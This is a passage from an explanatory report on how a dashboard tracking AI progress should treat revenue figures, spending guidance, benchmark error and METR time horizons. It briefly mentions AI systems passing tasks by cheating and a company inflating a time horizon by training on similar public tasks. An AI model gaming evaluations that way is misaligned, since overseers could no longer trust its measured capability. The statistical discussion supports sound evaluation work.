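Adding spending commitments and capital spending together can also count the same computers twice. Anthropic has committed to pay Google's cloud business $121.3 billion, and Google pays for the data centres behind that business out of its capital spending. A dashboard can show Anthropic's commitment or Google's capital spending, but their sum has no clear meaning.

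### Company revenue

Recognised revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts for goods or services it has delivered. If a customer pays $12 million in advance for AI services and uses $1 million worth in the first month, the company recognises $1 million that month, even though it has received $12 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that Anthropic recognises much of its revenue this way, so the timing of that revenue depends on customers' usage.

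Run-rate revenue takes a recent short period and multiplies it up to a year. Consider an invented company that is growing quickly:

| Months | Revenue each month | Total |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| April to June | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| July to September | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| October, November, December | $0.6 billion, $0.8 billion, $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
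| Whole year | | $6.0 billion |

In December the company can announce a run rate of $12 billion, twelve times its latest month's revenue, although it took in $6 billion over the year. Multiplying the last quarter's revenue by four gives $9.6 billion. All three figures are accurate, but headlines often drop the words "run rate", and "revenue of $12 billion" would be false.

The gap between a company's run rate and its actual revenue over the past year depends mostly on how fast it is growing. Alphabet's revenue was 25% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If growth is steady at that rate, the latest quarter multiplied by four is only 8% or 9% above the past year's revenue, so it matters little which one is used. The invented company's run rate is twice its revenue for the year. Run rates therefore differ most from actual revenue at the fast-growing AI companies that quote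 them most often.

A reader who wants to know how much customers are paying for AI now will learn more from a run rate than from recognised revenue for a full year, which reflects an average that may be many months out of date. But no accounting standard defines run rate, so each company can choose its own formula.

Anthropic publishes its run-rate formula, which Ehsan describes. It multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, since 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days, and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If usage fees were $5 billion and subscriptions $1.3 billion (an invented split), the run rate would be $65 billion plus $15.6 billion, or about $81 billion. Every extra $100 million of usage in those 28 days adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if it comes from one customer's unusually large project.

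Anthropic warns that the run rate can swing with holidays, is no substitute for revenue under accounting rules, and is not a forecast. It can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic estimated such customers at 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026. If the same share applied to the run rate, these customers would account for $4 billion to $6 billion of it. Anthropic also expects growth in the run rate to slow, possibly sharply.

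Anthropic's recognised revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth from one quarter to the next fell from about 144% to about 47%. The run rate grew at almost the same pace in October as revenue did in the third quarter, although it can look like an acceleration because the rise is measured over a single month. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so reaching $81 billion by the end of October meant a rise of 14% in a month, which compounds to about 48% over three months.

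### Gross and net booking

Many customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company, which passes on most of the money and keeps a share. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. If the AI company books the sale gross, it records $100 of revenue and a cost of $20. If it books the sale net, it records $80 of revenue, though it keeps $80 either way. Under accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it, so two companies with similar sales can book them differently because of details in their contracts.

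*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Anthropic books its sales through cloud partners gross. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If half of the third quarter's $17.0 billion came that way and the cloud companies kept 20% of it (an invented share), net booking would reduce revenue by $1.7 billion, to about $15.3 billion. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Futurum Group, 2026) concludes that gross booking inflates Anthropic's headline figures next to those of companies that book net. That criticism is fair when comparing companies but less fair to Anthropic's own series, which remains comparable over time if the method and the share of sales through cloud partners stay about the same.

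OpenAI's figures are harder to classify. It filed for a share offering on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic (PitchBook, 2026), but by late October observers expected the offering only in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Until OpenAI publishes its accounts, its revenue figures are company statements, press reports or estimates. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, which is an unaudited company figure and a lower bound. In October, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) described OpenAI's revenue as accelerating, which would support an arrow on a dashboard but not a number. A chart that set Anthropic's filed $17.0 billion beside a leaked figure for OpenAI would compare different classes of figure, and possibly gross revenue with net.

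### How one figure changes as it moves between classes

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue appeared as a ratio, an estimate, a press figure and a company-reported amount in about a week. The S-1 of October 26 gave it only as 86 times the revenue of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors calculated about $16.9 billion from that ratio. Because any ratio between 85.5 and 86.5 rounds to 86, the calculation could determine revenue only to within about $200 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took $16.8 billion from a Bloomberg report. On November 2 Anthropic filed the actual amount, $16.956 billion.

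Some people had accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter's results. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the company had only 26 days after the quarter ended to prepare accounts to the standard of an S-1. Waiting for the filed figure would have delayed a dashboard by one week and corrected an error of about 1%. A team that needed a number immediately could reasonably have used $16.8 billion, labelled as a press report.

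Filings also change between versions. Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. The run rate for October was blank in the first amendment and appeared in the second, on November 10. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later. Anyone checking an entry sourced to "Anthropic S-1" therefore also needs the version and its date.

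### Rules for display

A chart should never join reported figures and guidance in one unmarked line. A line from $91.4 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2026 would suggest that Alphabet's spending had already risen by 119%, although about two months of 2026 remained when Alphabet gave its October guidance. The chart can instead use a solid bar for the $132.0 billion already spent, with a pale band above it reaching to the guidance of $195–205 billion. For a growth rate based only on reported figures, the dashboard can compare the first nine months of each year, which gives a rise of about 108%.

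A dashboard should keep "up to" and "at least" with the numbers they qualify. Ehsan reports that Anthropic has committed to up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. An entry of "5 gigawatts" would present that maximum as a definite amount, and a sum of several maximums would be correct only if every project reached its own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts what Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power at $269 billion or more. If the dashboard drops "or more", a fuller count published later will look like growth even if Anthropic has signed nothing new.

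Each entry should keep the figure's original wording and the date on which someone first stated it, because the date on a web page may be later. Sina's *AI烧钱”不能停？* (2026), a news item dated July 23, 2026, gives Alphabet's capital spending guidance as $91 billion to $93 billion. The item is a repost of old news, and Alphabet issued that guidance in October 2025, for 2025. By July 2026 Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion in half a year. A program that collected the latest guidance by publication date would have recorded a steep fall in spending on the same day that reports of a sharp increase appeared.

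The original wording guards against a different confusion. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion, and the company then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. If the dashboard's records contain only "Anthropic, $81bn, November 2026", nobody will be able to tell later which one it meant. A better entry for the run rate would be:

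"The company said on November 10, 2026 that its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at October 31, 2026. This figure includes sales through cloud partners at the full price and has not been independently verified."

When a company reports the actual figure, that figure replaces the guidance on the chart, and the old guidance moves to a list of misses. If the guidance was a range, the miss is zero when the result falls inside it, and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. The list should include the date of each forecast, because a company can predict a year's spending much more easily in October than in February.

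| Quantity | Earlier figure | Actual | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet capital spending, 2025 | $75 billion (guidance, February 2025) | $91.4 billion | 22% above |
| Alphabet capital spending, 2025 | $91–93 billion (guidance, October 2025) | $91.4 billion | None |
| Anthropic revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion (guidance via press report, by June 2026) | $11.6 billion | 6% above |
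| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion (press report, October 2026) | $17.0 billion | 1% above |
| Alphabet capital spending, 2026 | $175–185 billion (guidance, February 2026) | Due in early 2027 | Open |

In every miss so far, spending came in above guidance. The open row will probably be another such miss, since even the lower of the two trend estimates puts Alphabet's 2026 spending above the February range. Two companies in a boom are too few to justify adding, say, 20% to each new piece of guidance, and that correction would fail when accuracy mattered most, if spending turned down and companies began to spend less than they had guided. The dashboard can print the guidance as the company gave it and put the past misses next to it.

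## Deciding between a number, a range and a direction

A dashboard entry can report an indicator's level ("about 400 hospitals use AI for patient notes"), its change ("more hospitals use it than last year"), or both. The evidence for one may be much better than the evidence for the other. For instance, if the same 60 hospitals answer a survey every quarter, their answers can show that use is rising but not how many of the country's 1,000 hospitals use AI. A team should therefore check the level and the change separately, and print a number if the evidence supports the level and an arrow if it supports only the change.

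### Five tests in order

| Test | Form of the entry if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the unit have a clear definition? | Order of magnitude, if every reasonable definition gives the same one; otherwise "Not measurable at present" |
| 2. Was the method the same at both dates? | The latest value alone, with the series break marked and no arrow |
| 3. Is the value inside the range the instrument can measure? | Lower bound |
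| 4. Is the change larger than the error? | Rounded number with a range, and "no clear difference" in place of an arrow |
| 5. Could an outsider reproduce it? | Category, if several weak sources point to the same band; otherwise "Not measurable at present" |

The order of the tests matters because later tests rely on earlier ones. For example, nobody can calculate the error in a change if the two values measure different things. A measure that passes all five tests can appear as a number. If it fails more than one, all the corresponding restrictions apply, so a value that is off the scale and also comes from a new method is reported as a lower bound with no arrow.

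A unit is clearly defined if two people counting separately would get about the same answer. "AI models released this year" is not clearly defined, because one person may count every new version and small variant while another counts only new model families. If the first gets 400 and the second gets 40, the team can't reliably report even the order of magnitude. This problem is the easiest to fix, since the team only has to write a definition and count again.

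The second test is whether a change in how the indicator was measured could explain the change in the number. Suppose a survey in 2025 asked hospitals whether any of their doctors had tried AI for patient notes, and 420 said yes. The 2026 survey asked whether any doctor used it every week, and 380 said yes. The new question could explain the whole drop, and use may even have risen. The entry should be 380, with no arrow. If the surveyors also asked some of the hospitals the old question in 2026, they can find out which way the original series was moving.

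The third test is whether the measurement is near the limit of what the instrument can measure. METR's time horizons, for example, can't reliably distinguish between systems that can finish nearly all of the longest tasks in METR's task set.

For the fifth test, an independent check by someone with access is a reasonable substitute for reproduction. Outsiders can't recount Alphabet's capital spending, for example, but auditors can. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI leads, 26%, had not been checked this way when the company published it. A dashboard can still print it as an unaudited company figure, but not as the dashboard team's own measurement. The direction is safer to report than the level. If Anthropic graded both months in the same way, the grader would have had to become far more generous between February and August to produce the whole rise from under 1%.

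### Working the error test

The fourth test takes some arithmetic. Suppose last quarter's best AI system answered 82 of the 100 questions on a test correctly, and this quarter's best answered 85. It would be tempting to print an arrow pointing up. But the 100 questions are only a sample of those the test's makers could have written, and another 100 of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a score *p* on *N* questions it is:

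√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or 3.8 percentage points, for the older system's score of 82%, and 3.6 points for the newer system's 85%. The standard error of the difference is √(3.8² + 3.6²), or about 5.2 points. A 95% range extends almost two standard errors either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in the older system's favour to 13 points in the newer one's. The scores of two equally good systems would differ by 3 points or more over half the time, so the entry should read "no clear difference".

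To print "flat", a team needs evidence that any change is too small to matter, and it needs to decide beforehand how small that is. With a threshold of 2 points, it could print "flat" only if the whole 95% range lay between −2 and +2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method with such preset bounds to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. A range of −7 to +13 supports neither an arrow nor "flat", so a dashboard needs a separate entry for that case.

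Sampling error doesn't apply when people care about the particular questions themselves. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of important open problems in mathematics. If an indicator counts how many problems on a fixed, famous list AI has solved, a rise from 12 to 13 is a real rise of one, but it can't support a claim about how good AI is at mathematics in general.

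### Testing both systems on the same questions

The calculation above treats the two scores as if each system had taken a different test. If both answered the same questions, some of the luck is shared, since an unusually easy set of questions helps both. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by taking the difference between the two systems' results on each question.

Suppose both systems got the same 77 questions right and the same 10 wrong. The older system alone got 5 right, and the newer one alone got 8. Their scores are still 82 and 85, but their results differ on only 13 questions. The standard error of the difference is now √((0.13 − 0.03²)/100), or 3.6 points instead of 5.2. Here 0.13 is the share of questions on which their results differ, and 0.03 is the difference in their scores.

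The entry is still "no clear difference". If the two systems were equally good, each of the 13 questions would be like a coin toss, and 13 fair tosses split 8–5 or more unevenly about 58% of the time. A split of 11–2 would have been convincing, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance only about 2% of the time.

Pairing also reduces the number of questions a test needs. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between the two systems in this example, and a 5% risk of a false alarm, would need about 1,100 shared questions. If the systems answered different questions, each would need about 2,400. This saving is typical of the 40 pairs of public leaderboard models that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared, where pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15.

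Even large tests often can't separate neighbours on a leaderboard. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, yet 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten fell short of the same standard of 80% and 5%, as did 11 of the 40 pairs on the other leaderboard. Kotawala stresses that falling short means only that the test is too small for a gap of that size, not that the two models are equal. The choice of method can also matter. One pair differed by 0.46 points over the 10,042 questions of a test called HellaSwag, and that gap was statistically significant under one standard method but not under another. A dashboard team should not print an arrow that depends on which of two reasonable methods it used.

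A paired comparison requires the result on every question, but many developers publish only totals. According to Wang, the error of a paired difference is about the same as the error of a single score on many tests. For the two systems above, the single scores have errors of 3.8 and 3.6 points, and the paired difference has an error of 3.6 points. Someone who has only the totals can therefore use the simple formula as a rough guide, if both systems took the same test.

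Repeating the test helps too, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang finds that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, models that score around 50% have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be clear if the comparison is neither paired nor repeated. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

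Repeating questions can, however, make the error look smaller than it is. A system that answers 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers, and using 1,000 in the formula gives an error of 1.2 points for a score of 82%. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, the repeats add no information and the true error is still 3.8 points, about three times as large. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, reports that correctly calculated errors can be more than three times those usually published. Related questions cause a similar problem. When Kotawala accounted for models' tendency to do well or badly on whole subjects, the number of unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro rose from 4 to 6.

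Published standard errors therefore call for some caution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported error of 1.2 points should be between 2 and 3 points, and a 3-point difference that looked clear would no longer be clear. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urges developers to publish standard errors with their scores, and paired differences when they compare models. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, gives 95% ranges and paired tests, and states that the ranges leave out variation between repeated runs. A dashboard team can use such figures with much more confidence than a bare percentage.

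### A strict rule for a direction: the Transformation Tracker

Directional entries can be as rigorous as numbers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker grades 12 series of US economic data by how strongly each one points towards explosive growth driven by AI. In that scenario, machines do so much of the work that a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and growth becomes far faster than ever before. Economists can measure most of the series quite precisely, but they can't measure how close the economy is to explosive growth, so the lab grades the evidence instead of reporting a percentage.

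The lab began with six signs that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in a 2021 paper on whether an "economic singularity" was approaching. It kept three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software within that capital. It left out the other three for these reasons:

- How easily capital can replace labour. Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and to interpret.
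- A rising ratio of capital to output. Capital might pile up before automation raises output much, but each unit of capital would probably produce more later on, so the ratio could rise and then fall.
- Productivity growth that official accounts miss. By definition the usual statistics don't contain it, although the lab hopes to add a measure of its own.

The second omitted indicator, the ratio of capital to output, is measurable, but the lab could not say in advance which direction would count as evidence. If a dashboard showed such an indicator as an arrow, people could explain any movement afterwards as a sign of whatever they already believed.

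The lab then added interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more. It also added electricity, because automation on that scale would use a great deal of it. Two further series measure the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making the product, and the machines that make it, without paid human labour.

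For each series, the lab decides on a grade as follows:

1. It converts a share *s* into ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper or lower limit. Without this step, the simulations below could produce shares above 100%.
2. It fits a straight line to the data from the start of the series, typically 1997, up to 2019. It also models how long the series tends to stay above or below the line, since a good year often follows another good year.
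3. It uses this model to simulate an artificial history and fits a new line to it. Doing this many times shows how uncertain the original line is.
4. From each refitted model it simulates values for the years after 2019. These vary around the line's value in 2010, as if the trend had stopped there.
5. It compares the latest actual value, averaged over a year, with the simulated values averaged in the same way.

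If the actual value is at or below the 20th percentile of the simulated values, the evidence is "contradictory". Between the 20th and 80th percentiles it is "neutral". From the 80th percentile up to the 95th it is "mild", and from the 95th upwards it is "strong". The lab published these readings on July 1, 2026:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
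| Mild | Real 10-year interest rate; computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in output per hour of work; growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain); growth in energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the same share for whichever industry has the highest |
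| Contradictory | None |

The lab's overall verdict was that there was no decisive evidence of transformation.

### What the readings can bear

The cut-offs can be used to calculate what the tracker would show if nothing had changed. An indicator that still varied around its 2010 level would have a 5% chance of reaching "strong" in any given reading. With 12 independent indicators, the chance of at least one "strong" reading would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so a single one is weak evidence of change. The same reasoning applies to any dashboard with many rows. If each of 20 rows has a 5% risk of a false arrow, each issue will contain one false arrow on average.

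The July readings as a whole look less like chance. On average, 12 independent indicators that hadn't changed would give 0.6 strong readings, 1.8 mild, 7.2 neutral and 2.4 contradictory. Two or more strong readings would occur about 12% of the time, and six or more mild or strong readings only about 2%.

But the 12 indicators are not independent. Output per hour depends partly on output, electricity is a large part of energy use, and two of the shares include software. When indicators move together, the chance of at least one "strong" reading falls below 46%, but the chance that several reach "strong" or "mild" at once rises. The 2% is therefore too low, and nobody can say by how much without the underlying data.

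The baseline is a more serious difficulty. Because the lab holds it at the 2010 level, an old trend that continues will eventually count as evidence. Suppose a share stood at 30% in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points a year since, with ordinary variation of 2 points (one standard deviation). The 95th percentile around the 2010 level is 33.3%. The share would have passed it in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and by 2026 it would stand at 34.8% and still be rated "strong". If the baseline extended the old trend instead, 34.8% would be exactly average.

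This has happened with the tracker's two strong readings. According to the lab's notes, both indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. Neither shows a change when companies began to use generative AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

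The lab gives two reasons for its choice. The first concerns indicators that were falling before 2019. If the invented share had instead dropped by 0.3 points a year from 30% in 2010 and then stopped at 27.3% in 2019, a baseline that extended the fall would predict 25.2% for 2026. A share that had merely stopped falling would then look high enough to count as mild evidence of transformation. The lab wants such an indicator to recover to a higher level before counting it as evidence. The second reason is that the lab regards a trend's persistence as evidence. This makes sense if the shift from labour to capital is a long process that began before ChatGPT, because capital's share would then be expected to rise steadily.

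Both reasons are defensible, but a grade measured against the 2010 level is a reasonable way to tell whether the economy looks more like an automated one than it did then, and a poor way to tell whether AI has changed the economy's course. A dashboard could print a second grade next to the first, measured against the extended trend. A strong result on both would indicate a break from the trend, while a strong result against only the 2010 level would indicate that an old trend was continuing.

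The reading for capital's share may also fail the second test. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker mentions research suggesting that labour's share of income has not fallen if the accounting rules are held constant. If that is right, the apparent rise in capital's share is at least partly a series break. Economists disagree about this, and the entry should include a note about the dispute.

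A "neutral" reading can mislead because an average over the whole economy can hide a large change in one part of it. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. If a sector makes up 5% of an economy and its annual productivity growth rises by 6 percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only about 0.3 points, which ordinary swings could easily hide.

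### The case against arrows

The tracker also illustrates critics' objection that arrows and grades hide size. A reader can't tell from "strong" whether capital's share is 40% or 60%, and an indicator can change grade after a tiny movement, as real interest rates did in 2026. An earlier version of the tracker rated them neutral and the July version rated them mild, but the explanatory note was the same both times: rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. A small movement across the 80th percentile would be enough to change the count of mild readings from three to four, and someone who saw only the counts might think the evidence had become noticeably stronger.

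The other complaint is that people can pick a start date that gives them the arrow they want. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the share of computing and similar equipment in American business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since climbed back to roughly where it was in the early 2000s. An upward arrow starting in 2015 and a "flat" label starting in the early 2000s would both be accurate, so people can choose whichever supports their view of whether there is an AI boom. People can pick dates for numbers in the same way, but a reader who sees two numbers and their dates has some chance of noticing.

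Publishing the rule and the data behind the arrow addresses both complaints. The rule should state the starting date, the size of change that counts and the evidence that would reverse the arrow. With the data, a reader can see how large the change is and try a different starting date. The Federal Reserve (2026) provided the data in July, when it attached a file of all the relevant series and their public sources to a note on AI's economic effects. The Stanford lab has published enough of its rule for others to criticise it, as the objections to the 2010 baseline show, but has left further details of the method for a working paper.

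Publication doesn't cure everything. A team could try ten rules in private and publish the one whose arrows it likes. It should therefore fix the rule before the data arrive and, if it later changes the rule, recalculate the old readings as well. Where the data allow, it should also put the size of the change beside the arrow. An entry based on the 60 hospitals might read:

"Hospital use of AI for patient notes is rising. In the past year, 9 of the same 60 hospitals started using it and 1 stopped. The hospitals volunteered for the survey, so these figures do not give a national total."

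This is a paired comparison, with hospitals in place of test questions. If hospitals were as likely to stop using AI as to start, a split of 9–1 or more lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The arrow therefore passes the error test, even though nobody knows how many of the country's 1,000 hospitals use AI.

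## Measures of capability

Many measures of AI capability, like the survey of 60 hospitals, give better evidence of a change than of a level. Dashboards mostly use benchmark scores, which give the share of a test's problems a system solves; time horizons, which express ability as a length of human work; and composite scales, which combine many benchmarks into one number.

### Benchmark scores and saturation

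A dashboard can report a mid-range benchmark score as a number with its standard error, but scores near either end of the range are harder to interpret. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but random guessing would have earned 25% (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Near the top, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a system can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise.

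Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, reached this point much faster. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

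The revision creates a series break. An invented test of 50 problems, 8 of them faulty, shows how much a break can matter. A weak system that solves 3 of the 50 scores 6%. If the test's owners remove the faulty problems, it can score at most 3 out of 42, or 7%. A strong system that solves 42 of the 50 scores 84%, but would score 100% on the revised test if the 8 it missed were the faulty ones. A revision of this size could explain all of a rise from 84% to 97.6%, but not a rise from 5% to 97.6%. A dashboard can therefore report that scores on Tier 4 rose enormously after its launch, but it should leave a gap in the line at the revision and avoid comparing the scores just before and just after it.

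Once a test is saturated, its row should no longer have an arrow. A flat line would suggest that AI had stopped improving at mathematics, when it had only run out of problems. The entry could read:

"Saturated in September 2026. The best score was 97.6%, on the revised version. This test no longer shows whether AI is improving."

A harder test needs its own row on the dashboard and its own line on the chart. Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, when the best system scored 13.4% on it. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU that year. A single line joining the two tests' scores would suggest that AI's knowledge had fallen sharply, even though scores on the new test rose to 44.7% by April 2026.

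Even an unsaturated score has no fixed unit of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" needs an interval scale of AI capability, and that nobody has one. If Lewis is right, a score can show which system is better at something but not by how much. The score is still an exact count of problems solved, and a dashboard can report it as one.

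### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon covers a much wider range of ability than most benchmarks, because METR mixes tasks that take people a few seconds with tasks that take them many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, none longer than about 30 hours.
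2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, METR records a 2-hour task. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. Each attempt either passes or fails, and reviewers look for passes that the system obtained by cheating.
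4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes people a time *t*, the predicted chance of success is:

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 for any β. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures give an *h* of about 12 hours and imply a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 91% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at about 1 hour and 10 minutes, and METR also publishes this 80% horizon.

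A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The system's 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its chance of success can differ widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

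### How wrong a single horizon can be

METR's first time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the system's attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The top of this interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference of about three and a half doublings. That is about a year of progress at METR's November 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or two years at its original rate of one every 7 months. METR researchers take the interval seriously, and one of them admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. A dashboard should round the estimate to "about 5 hours (2 to 20)".

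The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new version of the measure, raised the number of tasks that were at least 8 hours long from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours and 20 minutes, and the top of the interval was now only about 4 times the bottom.

Better models soon widened the intervals again. Lee gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was then 14.5 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by another METR researcher, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. If a system can solve most of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence of where the system's ability ends. In May 2026 METR added a notice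 to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A dashboard should report a value above that limit as a lower bound, but "at least 16 hours" may be too high, because the estimate might be 18 hours with an interval that starts at 7. The bottom of the interval is safer, so the entry would be "at least 7 hours; the estimate is beyond the range METR can measure".

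Adding harder tasks is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Having few tasks also makes the measure easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the 1-to-4-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

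### How much the method matters

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own calculation. A penalty term in the fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other choices that a reasonable analyst might have made. These are some of its results for Opus 4.6:

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
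| METR's published estimate | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks, and adjust for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counting every short task as solved lowers Opus 4.6's horizon, even though it can only improve the model's record. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes METR's curve fall more gently and cross 50% at a longer task.

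The adjustment for errors in human times matters because the errors are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one-third and three times the task's true time. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times were therefore probably recorded as longer than they are, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR is very uncertain about the size of this effect and can't rule out that correcting for it would reduce those horizons by anywhere from 0 to 60%.

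Opus 4.6 does worse on the private tasks, but nearly all of the difference comes from a few public machine learning tasks of a kind at which it is unusually good. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

All the estimates in the table lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was therefore a fair guide to the error, but most of the alternatives METR tried gave a lower horizon than the published estimate.

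Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated the relationship instead of assuming its shape. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. An AI system therefore had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did, according to all 12 measures they used. The improvement was largely in predictions for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

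Hours form a ratio scale, so one horizon can be called ten times as long as another. This doesn't imply that the model with the longer horizon is ten times as capable. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the steady relationship will continue for tasks longer than those METR has tried.

### Why the growth rate can be firmer

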